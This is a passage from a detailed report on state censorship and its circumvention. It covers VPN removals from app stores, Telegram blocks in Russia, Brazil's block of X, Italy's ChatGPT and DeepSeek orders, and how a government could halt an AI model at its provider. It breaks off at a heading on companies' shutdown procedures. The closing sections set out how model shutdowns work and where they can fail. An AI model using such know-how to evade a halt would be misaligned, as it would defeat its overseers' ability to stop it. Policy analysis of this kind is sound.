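
Governments can also try to stop people from downloading these apps. India demanded that app stores remove Bitchat, Bridgefy and Briar in July 2026 but reportedly dropped the demand within a day, according to The Tech Trace's *The Indian govt's crackdown on Bluetooth-enabled messaging apps that wasn't?*. Copies already installed could have kept exchanging messages even if the stores had complied.

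### Reaching beyond the mesh

A mesh connects people to one another but not to the internet. The students at Jantar Mantar could tell friends where to find food, but a nearby tea seller lost business because most of his customers normally paid by phone, which required an internet connection. The students couldn't upload large videos either. They collected photographs from one another and made short films to post on Instagram once they were back online.

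One phone with internet access can connect a mesh to the outside world. That access might come from a satellite dish at home, an approved line or a foreign SIM card near a border. IPTF, a privacy project linked to the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, describes a design in which the sender encrypts a message for a chosen relay, and other people's phones, which can't read the message, store it and pass it along until it reaches the relay. Bitchat's documentation describes a more limited design, in which a phone holds a private message until it can reach the recipient by Bluetooth or the internet.

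A one-minute video of 100 megabytes contains as much data as 400,000 messages of the size used in the simulations, so people would usually do better to carry footage by hand to an internet connection. Questions to an online AI model are only text, so someone with a connection could forward them from the mesh and send back the answers. But everyone would depend on that one link and on the company continuing to run the service.

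## App stores, hosting companies and penalties for users

Bitchat can relay messages without the internet, but most people have to get the app from Apple's or Google's store first. VPN companies depend on the same stores and also rent servers from hosting companies. If a government can't detect a tool's traffic, it can pressure these companies or threaten the tool's users.

### Apple's removals in Russia, China and India

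In most countries an iPhone can install apps only from Apple's App Store, so if Apple removes an app, most iPhone owners can't install it. China took advantage of this early. Apple told American senators that in 2017 it had removed 674 VPN apps from its Chinese store.

Russia now demands far more app removals than any other country. Apple removed seven apps there at the authorities' request in 2022, 12 in 2023, 171 in 2024 and 1,213 in 2025, according to Meduza's *Apple removed 1,213 apps at Russia’s internet regulator’s request in 2025* (2026). The 2025 figure is well over half of the 2,045 government-requested removals worldwide listed in Apple's *2025 App Store Transparency Report*. Apple doesn't disclose which apps it removed. The Russian investigative outlet iStories believes most were VPNs, which is likely, because Roskomnadzor sent Google 801 demands to remove circumvention services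 that year.

China accounted for 196 removals from Apple's App Store in 2025. It had 1,307 in 2024, but 1,131 of those were games without the required licence, according to heise online's *Apple's App Store transparency report*. The other 176 are close to the 2025 total, so the drop doesn't mean that China has become more tolerant of VPNs. The 2025 figures also exclude VPN apps that Apple removed years ago and never restored.

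The Russian authorities have also obtained more removals of VPN apps than they have disclosed. As of September 2024, they had acknowledged 25, but the monitoring group GreatFire found 98 VPN apps missing from Apple's Russian App Store, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Apple removes nearly 60 additional VPNs from its Russian App Store* (2024).

Roskomnadzor also targets apps that provide no VPN service themselves. The Moscow Times' *Apple возобновила зачистку VPN по требованиям Роскомнадзора* (2026) reports that Apple told the developers of Incy on 27 October 2026 that it had removed their app from the Russian store. Incy has no servers of its own, and users enter the settings of a server they have found or set up elsewhere. A similar app, Happ, disappeared in June but returned within days.

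Apple removes an app only from the store of the country that demanded its removal, so people with an Apple account registered abroad can still download it. Copies already on people's phones keep working but no longer receive updates. Losing updates matters more for a VPN than for most apps, because developers use them to change how the VPN disguises its traffic once censors have learned to recognise it. A removal may therefore have little effect in the first week but much more after a few months.

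In India, Apple and Google removed several VPN apps in January 2025 after an order from the home ministry. Apple counted 54 app removals of all kinds in India that year. Rules issued in 2022 require VPN companies to keep customer records, and many refuse.

Apple removed Bitchat from its Chinese store in February 2026 and withdrew the test version, according to Finance Magnates' *Apple Removes Dorsey’s Bitchat in China Citing "Social Mobilization Rules"*. Mendes's *Apple pulls Jack Dorsey’s messaging app from the Chinese App Store* explains that China's internet regulator had cited a rule requiring apps that can influence public opinion or mobilise people to pass a security assessment before launch. An early removal can do more harm to a mesh app than to a VPN, because a mesh app is useful only if other people have it too. India demanded Bitchat's removal only in July 2026, during a protest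 whose participants had already downloaded it.

### Google's resistance in Russia

Google has been less willing than Apple to remove VPNs in Russia. GreatFire recorded 214 Russian removal orders to Google between 12 March and 1 April 2025, 212 of them for VPNs and similar tools. Only six of the targeted apps were unavailable afterwards, according to TechRadar's *Russia demands over 200 VPNs are removed from the Play Store*.

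In February 2026 a Russian court fined Google more than 22 million roubles ($288,000) for distributing VPNs, TASS reported (Stolyarov, 2026). The fine was less than one minute's revenue for Google's parent company, Alphabet.

Russians downloaded VPN apps from Google's store 9.2 million times the next month, 14 times as many as in March 2025, according to Meduza's *Kommersant reports Russian users downloaded VPN apps 9.2 million times in March* (2026). Unlike Proton VPN's percentages, these are absolute numbers, but downloads may exceed the number of people because one person may try several apps to find one that works. The five most popular apps had 7.3 million active users in total at the end of 2025. If Google complied, many of these people could still install a VPN, because Android phones can install apps from other stores and from files.

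### Iran's unofficial app stores

American sanctions have largely shut Iranians out of Apple's App Store. Apple doesn't let residents of Iran open an account, although the US government has explicitly allowed companies to provide Iranians with communication software since 2022. Many Iranian internet providers also block the store. Iranians use unofficial stores instead, and *Taking a Bite Out of the Forbidden Fruit* (Khanlari and Rahmati, 2026) is the first detailed study of them.

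The researchers collected app packages and descriptions from three popular stores between 14 April and 1 October 2025 and found 1,767 different apps. About 510 were unavailable in Apple's store, and most of these were Iranian. Two of the stores publish lifetime download counts, which total 38 million. People mostly use these stores for ordinary purposes. Finance and travel apps, including taxi services, were the most downloaded, and banking apps made up about two-thirds of the Iranian apps that all three stores carried.

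The stores misuse two arrangements that Apple provides for developers. One lets a developer install test versions on up to 100 registered iPhones a year, and the other lets a company install its own apps on its employees' phones. Customers pay about $2 to $4 for three months, at the researchers' exchange rate, and the store signs each app with a developer's certificate so that the phone will accept it. When Apple discovers the misuse and revokes the certificate, every app that depends on it stops working at once. Users can lose notes, files and other data stored only in the app.

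The apps are also often out of date. In the two larger stores, about 80% received no update during the study. More than half of those in one store were over four months behind Apple's version, and more than half in the other were over 13 months behind. Old versions may contain security flaws that the developers have since fixed.

The researchers compared 530 copies with the official versions and found known cracking tools or other traces of piracy in 360. One of these tools, present in 186 apps, can change how an app behaves while it is running and could be used to steal passwords. Most of the alterations seem intended to unlock paid features or help people cheat at games, and the study doesn't show that any store stole passwords. Repackaging generally didn't weaken the apps' encryption in transit. Over 99% of the recorded connections were encrypted, and the unencrypted ones also occurred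 in the official versions.

An unofficial store can ignore Apple's rules, but signing up requires an Iranian phone number and an Iranian means of payment, so the Iranian authorities could identify its customers if they seized its records. The risk is serious for anyone who wants a forbidden app but small for someone who needs a taxi app.

### Telegram in Russia, 2018 to 2020

Russia's regulator, Roskomnadzor, began blocking Telegram on 13 April 2018, after the company refused to give its encryption keys to the FSB, according to Meduza's *Russia unblocks Telegram* (2020). Its mass blocking of cloud addresses interrupted Russian access to Amazon and Google cloud services and took university and national news sites offline, according to Fortune (2020). Telegram's Russian audience still doubled to 30 million during the ban, and senior Kremlin officials kept using the app.

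Roskomnadzor lifted the ban on Telegram in June 2020 and praised the app's founder, Pavel Durov, for being willing to fight terrorism and extremism. Pigman thinks the episode exposed political limits as well as technical ones, because Russia's elites had ignored the ban.

Amazon's and Google's size protected Telegram, but circumvention tools could not depend on either company. In April 2018, Google and then Amazon moved to stop customers from disguising a connection to one service as a connection to another site on the same cloud. Google said it had never officially supported the practice. Several circumvention tools had relied on it and had to find other companies that still allowed it.

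### Telegram in Russia in 2026

The second campaign against Telegram began in August 2025, when the authorities stopped calls on the app. They then tested complete blocks in some regions and, in February 2026, slowed the app across the country, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). OSW's *Russia blocks Telegram and cracks down on VPNs* (2026) reports that Telegram's availability without a VPN fell to 5% in the first ten days of April.

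The biggest technical change since 2018 is that Roskomnadzor now has filtering equipment in providers' networks and can block Telegram's traffic without blocking everything else on the same server. In November 2026, users reported that even new, private Telegram proxies stopped working within minutes, while websites on the same machines stayed up. Antipov (2026) describes these reports in *Прокси для Telegram живут считаные минуты. РКН вышел на новый уровень блокировок* but notes that no large-scale measurement confirms them. That autumn's VPN blocks were much cruder, hitting whole ranges of IP addresses. Telegram's own protocol is probably easier to single out than VPN traffic, which can be disguised in many ways.

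The government also asked major Russian platforms to restrict the use of their sites and apps by people with a VPN switched on, and by mid-April they had done so. Someone who reads Telegram through a VPN may therefore have to turn it off to shop and on again to read messages. As with VKontakte in Ukraine, a small repeated delay can discourage even people who know how to get around a block.

Telegram's monthly audience was still over 94 million in the first quarter of 2026, only about 1.5% lower than in the previous quarter. On 4 April, Meduza's *Telegram founder says 65 million Russians use app daily via VPN* (2026) reported Durov's claim of 65 million daily users, which suggested the block had barely worked. That figure is hard to reconcile with BFM.ru's *Охваты Telegram и WhatsApp падают, а Instagram и Discord* (2026), which reported that Telegram's daily reach fell by 50% between January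 and May.

Telegram's monthly audience in Russia fell from 90.8 million to 75.7 million in the year to August, and its average daily reach fell from 55.3% to 28.7% of people aged 12 or over, according to Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Две трети рекламодателей сохранят приоритет Telegram до конца года* (2026). Russia has roughly 125 million people in that age group, so the daily audience fell from about 69 million to 36 million. The share of monthly users who opened the app on an average day fell from about three-quarters to less than half. Most people had kept some access but used it less often. Meduza's *Russia has been blocking Telegram for months* (2026) reports that people were leaving because the workarounds had made the app too cumbersome.

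The fall may have stopped since. In October, CNews' *Впервые с начала блокировок число российских пользователей WhatsApp рвануло вверх* (2026) reported that WhatsApp's audience on Android phones was growing for the first time since the blocks began, and that Telegram's was growing at a similar rate. It is too early to tell whether the recovery will last. Even in August, Telegram had more than twice the 30 million Russian users it had when the first ban ended, because it had grown so much in the meantime.

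The first campaign made Telegram more popular while damaging other companies. The second roughly halved the app's daily use, apparently with far less damage to other services, but tens of millions of people could still read it. The second approach therefore succeeded in reducing use, but it would be a poor way to stop a determined group from communicating.

### Brazil's block of X

Brazil's 2024 block of the social network X arose from a dispute over whether a foreign company had to obey the country's courts. X had refused to suspend accounts as ordered by Supreme Court justice Alexandre de Moraes. It closed its Brazilian office in August, saying that he had threatened its legal representative with arrest. On 30 August, Moraes ordered internet providers to block X until it obeyed his orders, paid its fines and appointed a new representative.

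The order originally required Apple and Google to remove X and a number of VPN apps from their stores. Moraes withdrew this requirement within hours, before the companies had to act. Removing the VPNs would have affected companies and individuals who used them for reasons unrelated to X. He kept a daily fine of 50,000 reais (about $9,000, more than a year's average pay) for anyone who used a VPN to reach X.

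On 18 September many Brazilians could use X again without a VPN. X had moved its traffic to Cloudflare, where it shared addresses with banks and other services, so internet providers couldn't block X by address without cutting those off too. X said the return was an unintended result of changing network providers. Cloudflare then cooperated with the telecoms regulator to separate X's traffic, and internet providers restored the block within about a day.

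Telegram was protected from blocking in Russia for two years from 2018 because it shared IP addresses with important services. The same method protected X in Brazil only until the company providing the shared addresses agreed to help block it. X then appointed a representative and paid its fines, and Moraes restored access on 8 October.

It is unclear how much the threat of a fine deterred people. The rival network Bluesky gained more than two million users in the first week, most of them Brazilian, so many people had an easy legal alternative. People may have used X less because they feared a fine, found access inconvenient or saw their friends leave.

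### Penalties in Russia, Pakistan and Kashmir

Russia has mostly avoided punishing people simply for using a VPN. Russia.Post reports that the digital minister, Shadaev, tried to avoid such penalties while the security services pressed for tougher measures. At least 40% of Russians are thought to use VPNs, so a general ban would turn tens of millions into offenders. The police could prosecute only a tiny share of them, and many would have no interest in opposition politics.

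Russia's ban on advertising and popularising VPNs covers web pages that explain how to set one up, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Apple bows to Kremlin pressure to remove leading VPNs from Russian AppStore* (2024). The authorities issued the first fine for advertising VPNs in January 2025, Human Rights Watch reports. Since September 2025, the authorities can also fine people 3,000 to 5,000 roubles for deliberately searching for material on the state's list of extremist content, with or without a VPN.

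Advertising on Telegram in Russia provides some evidence that penalties deter little when they are not enforced. The country's competition authority declared such advertising illegal, but companies increased their budgets for it while the authority had not yet begun to issue fines, according to CNews' *Блокировки нипочем. Рекламодатели увеличивают бюджеты в Telegram* (2026). Rossiyskaya Gazeta's figures from August show a 2% rise in the average monthly number of registered advertisements, even though the audience had shrunk. Businesses are easier to trace than private VPN users, so unenforced penalties would probably deter those users even less.

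Pakistan has tried to limit VPN use to approved users. Its telecoms regulator told businesses and freelancers to register their VPNs by 30 November 2024, and the interior ministry asked it to block unregistered ones. The deadline passed without a general block, after government lawyers reportedly advised that the law didn't allow one. The regulator then turned to licensing VPN providers. Licensing lets it hold a company responsible, but customers who want privacy from the state have little reason to choose a provider the state supervises.

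The authorities in Jammu and Kashmir, a territory administered by India, have acted against individual VPN users. In January 2020, after more than five months without mobile internet, they restored slow access to a list of approved sites. Many Kashmiris used VPNs to reach social media. In February police opened a case under India's anti-terrorism law against people who had done so, and residents reported that soldiers were checking phones for VPN apps. Since then, officials in several districts have banned VPNs for weeks at a time.

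A soldier can find a VPN app by inspecting a phone, without having to recognise encrypted traffic, and a frightened owner may delete the app before reaching the checkpoint. Searches may therefore strongly deter VPN use, especially where people pass checkpoints every day. But nobody has measured how many Kashmiris gave up VPNs, and those who did could reinstall them later.

### Public money for free tools

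Charging for a VPN excludes many of the people who need one most. Visa, Mastercard and PayPal don't operate in Iran, so even Iranians who can afford a foreign subscription struggle to pay for it. Free tools avoid this problem, but somebody has to pay for their servers, and the cost rises with every new user.

The US government has been a major funder of circumvention tools, partly through the Open Technology Fund. The fund's president told Reuters in September 2024 that about 46 million people a month were using American-backed VPNs, and that the fund couldn't keep up with growing demand. In March 2025 President Trump ordered the agency that finances the fund to cut its work to the minimum required by law, and the agency cancelled the fund's grant. The fund sued, and the agency withdrew the cancellation later that month, but the two continued to argue in court over payments.

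In early 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that American officials had moved money from other internet freedom projects in Iran to buy the Starlink terminals they smuggled in after the January crackdown. A terminal works when the international gateway is closed and a VPN usually doesn't, but Psiphon alone has reached far more Iranians than Starlink. Cutting support for VPNs would affect more people in months without a shutdown, and a government could benefit from the cuts without improving its filters.

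### When companies comply

Threats to local staff have been effective. During Russia's parliamentary election in September 2021, Apple and Google removed an app that the opposition leader Alexei Navalny's team used to recommend candidates, after the authorities threatened to prosecute the companies' employees in Russia. Google's Russian subsidiary filed for bankruptcy in 2022 after the authorities seized its bank account. That left Google with less to lose in Russia, which may help explain its later resistance over VPNs.

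Apple doesn't fit this explanation as well. It stopped selling its products in Russia in March 2022 but went on removing apps there, including another from Navalny's team in 2024. It may be more cautious because its store is the only normal source of apps for Russian iPhone owners, so blocking it would hurt them more than blocking Google's store would hurt Android users. Apple also has a general policy of following local law, and exceptions in Russia would be awkward to defend in China, where it earns much more. Greater China accounts for roughly 15% of its sales.

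When Russia's wishes conflicted with Western sanctions, Apple and Google followed the sanctions. Apple removed the state-backed messenger Max on 3 June 2026, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Apple removes Russia's biggest social network from App Store*, and later that month removed VKontakte and other apps from the same company, VK. The Record's *Russia accuses Apple of ‘political censorship’ after VK apps removed* reports that Apple told the BBC it was complying with sanctions but didn't specify which ones. Google kept VK's apps until the European Union sanctioned the company in July, then removed Max and VKontakte within three days, according to Meduza's *Google Play removes Max, Russia’s Kremlin-backed messenger, and VKontakte* (2026). Breaking sanctions could have brought both companies far heavier penalties than Russia's $288,000 fine, in markets that matter much more to them.

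Russia had prepared a partial alternative in RuStore, an Android app store that VK developed. The sanctions forced VK to sell RuStore hurriedly to senior managers, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports, but people could still download VK's apps there. The Kremlin's spokesman advised iPhone owners who needed the apps to switch to Android, which lets people install apps from outside the official store and suits VPN users for the same reason.

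A company with no staff or assets in a country is much harder to coerce. In July 2026 the FSB charged Durov in his absence with assisting terrorist activity, according to Kommersant's *Какие претензии предъявляли к Telegram в России и за рубежом* (2026), but he lives abroad and the charge hasn't made Telegram comply. France had more leverage because its police were able to arrest him when he landed near Paris in August 2024. The following month, Telegram said it would respond to valid legal requests by giving authorities the phone numbers and IP addresses of users who broke its rules.

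## Blocking an AI service in one country

App stores choose which apps to offer in each country, and AI chatbot companies can likewise choose where to offer their chatbots. A government that wants to block a chatbot can order the company to refuse local users or order internet providers to block its site. Either way, the service keeps running elsewhere, so someone who appears to be connecting from abroad may still be able to use it.

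### Italy's order against ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted against OpenAI on 30 March 2023, four months after the company released its chatbot ChatGPT to the public. A data breach had just exposed some users' personal data and queries. Liguori and Foco (2023) summarise the decision in *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation*. The Garante found that OpenAI did not tell people how it used their data, had no proper legal basis for training its models on that data, and gave inaccurate information about real people. OpenAI's terms also set a minimum age of 13, but the service did not check users' ages.

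The order required OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy as soon as it received the decision. It did not require internet providers to block anything. A chatbot can hardly answer people without processing data about them, so in practice OpenAI had to stop serving users there. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company would "of course defer" to the Italian government, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy but OpenAI still under review* (2023).

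OpenAI complied with Italy's ChatGPT ban by using what TechRadar's *VPN downloads skyrocket following Italy ChatGPT ban* calls a "basic geoblock", which users could get past with a VPN. It also refunded paying Italian customers and stopped renewing their subscriptions.

OpenAI offered to meet the regulator on 3 April, and they held a video conference two days later. On 11 April the Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set nine conditions, seven of them due by the end of the month. OpenAI had to explain how it trained its models, let people object to the use of their data, correct or delete false information about them, and ask Italian users their age. The age check relied on the age users typed in. The other two conditions, a plan for verifying ages and a public information campaign, could follow later. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Restores ChatGPT in Italy, Addresses Regulator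 Demands* (2023) reports that OpenAI restored access on 28 April, four weeks after withdrawing it.

The Garante's later fine achieved less than its temporary order, which had produced the changes the regulator wanted. The Garante announced the €15 million fine against OpenAI in December 2024 (ABC News, *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*). A court in Rome annulled it in March 2026 because the Garante lacked jurisdiction, without examining whether OpenAI had broken the law (ADVANT Nctm, *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order*, 2026).

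### Did Italian programmers' output halve?

The best-known claim about the ban is that it halved the output of Italian programmers for two working days, after which they found ways round it and recovered. The economists Kreitmeir and Raschky made this claim in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), which they finished while the ban was still in force. They used records from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, which timestamps every public action. They compared 1,786 users in Italy with 6,407 in Austria and France on the Monday and Tuesday immediately before and after the ban began.

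The halving applies only to releases, which are versions of a program published for others to download, and only to users who named an employer or other organisation on their profile. On a given day about 2.4% of these users published a release, and the ban lowered that by an estimated 1.2 percentage points. About 960 of the Italian users were in this group, so the estimate amounts to about 23 fewer occasions on which an Italian user published a release, over the two days combined. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval running from a fall of about 9% to one of about 91%. Kreitmeir and Raschky found no measurable change in the same users' overall activity, or in anything they measured for users without an organisation.

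In June 2024 a larger study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), replaced this one. It followed over 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison and covered four working days on each side of the ban. Its main measure was whether a user did any productive work on GitHub on a given day, such as submitting or reviewing code, which about 23% of users did on an average day. The study estimated that the ban raised this share by 0.6 percentage points, with a confidence interval from a fall of 0.9 to a rise of 2.1, so the effect was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Even the largest fall in that range would be only about 4% of the usual level.

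Users who had opened their accounts in 2017 or later were roughly 10% more likely to be active in the first two working days of the ban, and project owners accepted more of these users' proposed changes. More experienced users, by contrast, closed fewer "issues", the bug reports and requests attached to a project. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT's faulty code had been slowing beginners down, though they can't rule out that ChatGPT was just distracting them.

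These findings also have limits. After the economists corrected for the number of outcomes they had tested, the rise in accepted changes was still significant at the usual 5% level, but the newer users' extra activity was not. Account age is also a rough guide to experience, since a veteran programmer may have joined GitHub in 2019. And the ban removed only one tool, while GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that also ran on OpenAI's technology, kept working in Italy.

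The revision removes the main support for the popular story, in which the recovery after two days showed that Italians had got around the ban. If overall output never fell, there was no recovery to explain. The second study doesn't report releases separately in its main results, so it doesn't directly refute the original figure. But a drop in releases among one group of users was never good evidence that the output of Italian programmers as a whole had halved.

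### How many Italians got round the geoblock

The direct evidence of circumvention is the same in both versions, although the economists now call it "tentative". They built a statistical stand-in for Italy from other EU countries to estimate what would have happened without the ban. Google searches about VPNs were 52 points above that estimate on Monday 3 April and averaged 21 points above it over the working week. These are points on Google's scale of relative interest, which is standardised for each country and period, so they don't mean that searches rose by 52% or that half of all Italian searches were about VPNs.

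Interest in VPNs faded within about three days. The economists think people had found one by then and stopped looking. That is plausible, but some may have given up.

They also measured use of the anonymity network Tor. The number of Italians connecting through bridges, Tor's unlisted relays, rose by almost 10%, while ordinary Tor use barely changed. Kreitmeir and Raschky reason that people chose bridges because they are harder for firewalls to detect. But a bridge gave no advantage in reaching ChatGPT. It hides the user's way into Tor from the local network, and Italian networks weren't blocking ChatGPT. The connection reaches ChatGPT from the last relay in the chain, which is an ordinary listed one with or without a bridge. Some users may not have known this, or the rise may have had another cause.

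The VPN company AtlasVPN claimed that VPN traffic from Italy rose by 400%, a figure with the same drawbacks as other VPN sellers' percentages. TechRadar reported the claim and added that Italians searched for "VPN" 600 times more than before, which was probably meant to be 600%.

Many Italians looked for a way around the ban, but we don't know what share of ChatGPT's users found one. Only OpenAI could have counted the Italian accounts that kept logging in from foreign addresses, and we have no such count. Regular users probably got through in large numbers, at least at home, because the ban was sudden, the company rather than its users faced penalties, and a VPN could bypass the block in seconds. Many employers don't let employees use a VPN of their choice on work computers.

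### DeepSeek's different answer

The Garante used the same legal power again in January 2025, against the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, and got a very different response. DeepSeek's app had just overtaken ChatGPT in downloads from Apple's store. On 28 January the Garante asked how the service handled personal data. Pollina's *DeepSeek blocked on Apple and Google app stores in Italy* reports that the app was gone from both companies' Italian stores the next day.

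The two companies behind DeepSeek replied that they had removed the app themselves, had never entered the Italian market and were not subject to EU data protection law. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) rejected this and ordered them to stop processing the data of people in Italy, with immediate effect and no end date. According to the order, officials who checked that day found that the website still opened and existing users could log in.

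The Garante's press release *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) announced that the authority "blocks DeepSeek". But the authority addressed its order only to the two Chinese companies, not to Italian internet providers, so the website would close only if DeepSeek complied.

DeepSeek seems not to have blocked users in Italy after the Garante's order. Italy's competition authority, AGCM (2025), was investigating whether the company warned users clearly enough that its chatbot can make things up. On 10 December 2025, more than ten months after the order, AGCM officials typed "Ciao, come stai?" and the chatbot answered. They were probably using an ordinary Italian connection, because their decision describes the website as accessible from Italy since November 2023 and mentions no interruption. ECC-Net Italia's *Artificial intelligence* states that the service returned only after DeepSeek had taken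 corrective measures, which is hard to reconcile with AGCM's account or with the Garante's finding that the website was open on the day of the order.

DeepSeek had told one Italian regulator that it didn't operate in Italy, but it eventually cooperated with another, AGCM. It didn't answer AGCM's first notice, in April 2025, but by September it had hired lawyers in Milan and was offering commitments, set out in AGCM's *PS12942* (2025). It promised warnings in Italian and an Italian translation of its terms of use, which visitors with Italian addresses would see automatically. AGCM described this as the first national adaptation of the site anywhere.

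The two cases differed mainly because OpenAI had more to lose. It had paying customers in Italy and hoped for many more across Europe. DeepSeek's chatbot was free, and the company had no offices outside China that a European authority could reach. AGCM's request for warning labels was also far easier to accept than an order to leave.

The average monthly audience for AI tools in Italy rose from 7.8 million in 2024 to 13.7 million in 2025, according to figures from the measurement company Comscore in Sensemakers' *AI e brand lift*. The figures suggest that Italians who lost the DeepSeek app had plenty of alternatives. The total includes DeepSeek but doesn't list it separately, so the data don't show how much the Garante's order reduced its audience.

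### Grok in Indonesia and Malaysia

In January 2026, Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, after people used it to make sexualised images of real women and children. Both countries restored access within weeks, once the company promised safeguards.

A government can block a service in the network without the company's consent, which makes this the obvious choice against a provider that behaves as DeepSeek did. But as with any other website block, people can get around it with a VPN. Grok is also built into the social network X, so people can still use it there when its own site and app are blocked, unless the government also blocks X or the company switches the feature off. Someone determined to make such images needed to get past the block only once. Neither block has been studied in the way Italy's has, and it is unclear how far either reduced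 the making of these images.

### Countries that providers exclude

Some providers close their services to a country without any order from its government. OpenAI had never offered ChatGPT in China, Russia or North Korea, though Kreitmeir and Raschky list all three as having banned it before Italy did. In China, the national firewall blocks ChatGPT, and OpenAI also refuses Chinese customers. By contrast, the Iranian government left ChatGPT reachable when it partially restored internet access in February 2026.

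People in excluded countries can reach these services through third parties. A reseller with an account in a permitted country can pass on customers' questions and send back the answers. The provider sees an account holder in, say, Singapore, and may not know who wrote the questions. Unlike VPN users, the reseller's customers don't need their own accounts with the provider.

Companies have stronger reasons than individuals to get round a block. In September 2026 American security agencies issued an advisory accusing Chinese AI developers of distillation, which means training a model on a very large number of answers from a stronger one. If the agencies are right, organisations in an excluded country had sustained access to services meant to be closed to them, though some of the answers could have come from models anyone can download. The accusation comes from a government competing with China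 over AI, but determined groups also got round earlier blocks.

### What a provider can check

The company that runs an AI service, unlike an internet provider, can see a user's account, payment and conversations even when the user connects through a VPN.

The Italian cases show some of this information in use. OpenAI had to identify its Italian subscribers to refund them, so it could also have suspended their accounts wherever they logged in from. Under DeepSeek's commitments to AGCM, the version of the terms of use depends on the visitor's IP address, which a VPN changes, but the warning under the chat box appears in Italian whenever someone writes in Italian, whatever their IP address. DeepSeek planned to use language only to choose a warning, but a provider could use it as one clue to where a user lives.

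| What the provider checks | What it can show | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | The country where a bank issued the card | Free users don't pay, and resellers use their own cards |
| Phone number | The country where the number is registered | Some people have a foreign number |
| Identity document | Who the account holder is, and often their nationality | Many lawful users refuse to provide one |
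| Company ownership | Whether a customer belongs to a firm in an excluded country | Owners can hide behind other companies |
| Patterns of use | Language, working hours, or many accounts acting alike | Emigrants and travellers can look like evaders |

Suspending customers based on a single clue can produce many mistakes, just as a VPN filter does. Suppose 150,000 paying customers write in Italian from foreign IP addresses. Of these, 100,000 live abroad and 50,000 are in Italy using a VPN. If the company suspends all of them, two thirds of the suspensions are wrong. Suppose also that 90% of the VPN users pay with an Italian card, but only 10% of the customers abroad do. If the company suspends only those who pay with an Italian card, it suspends 45,000 VPN users and 10,000 customers abroad, so about 82% of the suspensions are correct.

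Stricter checks also drive away lawful customers, as requests for government identification did in the web experiment on age checks. A provider that would lose those customers will not demand documents unless the law or a serious danger requires it.

The Garante apparently didn't require OpenAI to block people in Italy who used VPNs. Its first order covered people in Italy, including those using VPNs, but its conditions of 11 April don't mention VPNs and apply the new age check to "users connecting from Italy". An Italian teenager with a VPN could therefore avoid both the ban and the age check. The regulator wanted OpenAI to change how it handled data, and a geoblock that VPN users could bypass was enough for that purpose. A government that feared what a few people might do with a model would have to require much stricter blocking.

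### The European Commission's power over models

Since August 2026 the EU's AI Act has let the European Commission require the provider of a general-purpose AI model to restrict the model's availability on the EU market or withdraw it. Like the Garante's order, such an order would be addressed to the provider and depend on it to carry the order out.

Italy acted against only one service, ChatGPT, and Copilot kept running on OpenAI's technology. The European Commission's power applies to the model itself, so a restriction could also cover products that other companies have built on it. People looking for a substitute would then find fewer services that used the same model under a different name.

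Extending a block from Italy to the whole EU would do little to stop VPN users, because someone in Milan could use a server in Zurich or London as easily as one in Paris. It would help with account checks, however. A French card or a Spanish phone number suggests a lawful customer when only Italy is blocked, but would be a reason to look more closely if the whole EU were blocked.

The EU also has more leverage than Italy because its market has about 450 million people. A company that earns money there would very probably comply, as OpenAI did in 2023 for the much smaller Italian market. A provider with no staff, assets or paying customers in Europe could respond as DeepSeek did, and the Commission would then have to rely on national authorities and internet providers to block the service at the network level.

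## Stopping an AI service at its source

People can get round a national block on a chatbot because it still runs on its provider's servers. If the provider shuts down the model itself, people can still reach the servers through a VPN, a satellite dish or a phone mesh, but the model is no longer available there. Resellers lose access as well. Whether an order to shut down a model succeeds depends on who runs the model and what people can use instead, and hardly at all on the network.

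### What a provider switches off

When someone types a question into a chatbot, the provider's front-end servers check the account and pass the question to a machine in a data centre. That machine uses the model's weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that training produced, to compute the answer piece by piece. It holds the weights in the memory of specialised chips called accelerators. A large provider runs many identical copies of a model to serve many people at once.

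The provider can interrupt this process at several points. If its front-end servers stop accepting questions, the public loses the service within minutes, but the model stays loaded and the company's staff may still be able to use it. If the company also stops the programs that run the model, nobody can use it until someone restarts them, which is easy because the weights are still in storage. Deleting every stored copy of the weights would make the halt permanent, but it would also destroy something very expensive that the government might later want back.

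A halt order has to specify whether the company must only close its public service or also stop running the model internally. Closing the public service would satisfy a regulator worried about customers' personal data, as Italy's was in 2023, but it would do little about a danger that arises inside the company, where staff and automated programs may be using the same model. Researchers can detect an internet shutdown from another continent, and anyone can check whether a public chatbot still answers, but an authority that wanted to confirm an internal halt would need inspectors in the data centre or access to the company's records.

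### What the order has to cover

A government needs authority over a provider to stop its AI service at the source. The United States has far more authority over OpenAI, Anthropic and Google than any other country, and China has the most over DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. The European Commission can order a provider to withdraw a model from the EU market, but the model keeps running elsewhere. A provider with nothing to lose in a country can ignore that country's regulator, as DeepSeek did in Italy.

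The authority also has to know everywhere the model runs. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models from its own data centres, and Amazon and Google do the same with Anthropic's. Google also sells a version of its cloud that can run Gemini in a customer's own building, even without an internet connection. An order that covered only a provider's own website and app would miss all of these. GitHub Copilot kept working during Italy's ChatGPT ban for much the same reason.

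Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* says there is "no single plug to pull" because powerful AI systems run across many computers. This matters less if the provider cooperates, because the software that distributes a model to thousands of machines can also withdraw it from them, including machines in other countries. Machines that the provider doesn't control are harder to stop. If a foreign cloud company or customer holds a copy and refuses to stop running it, the government of that country has to act, and it may not share the fears of the government seeking the shutdown.

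### Companies' own shutdown procedures

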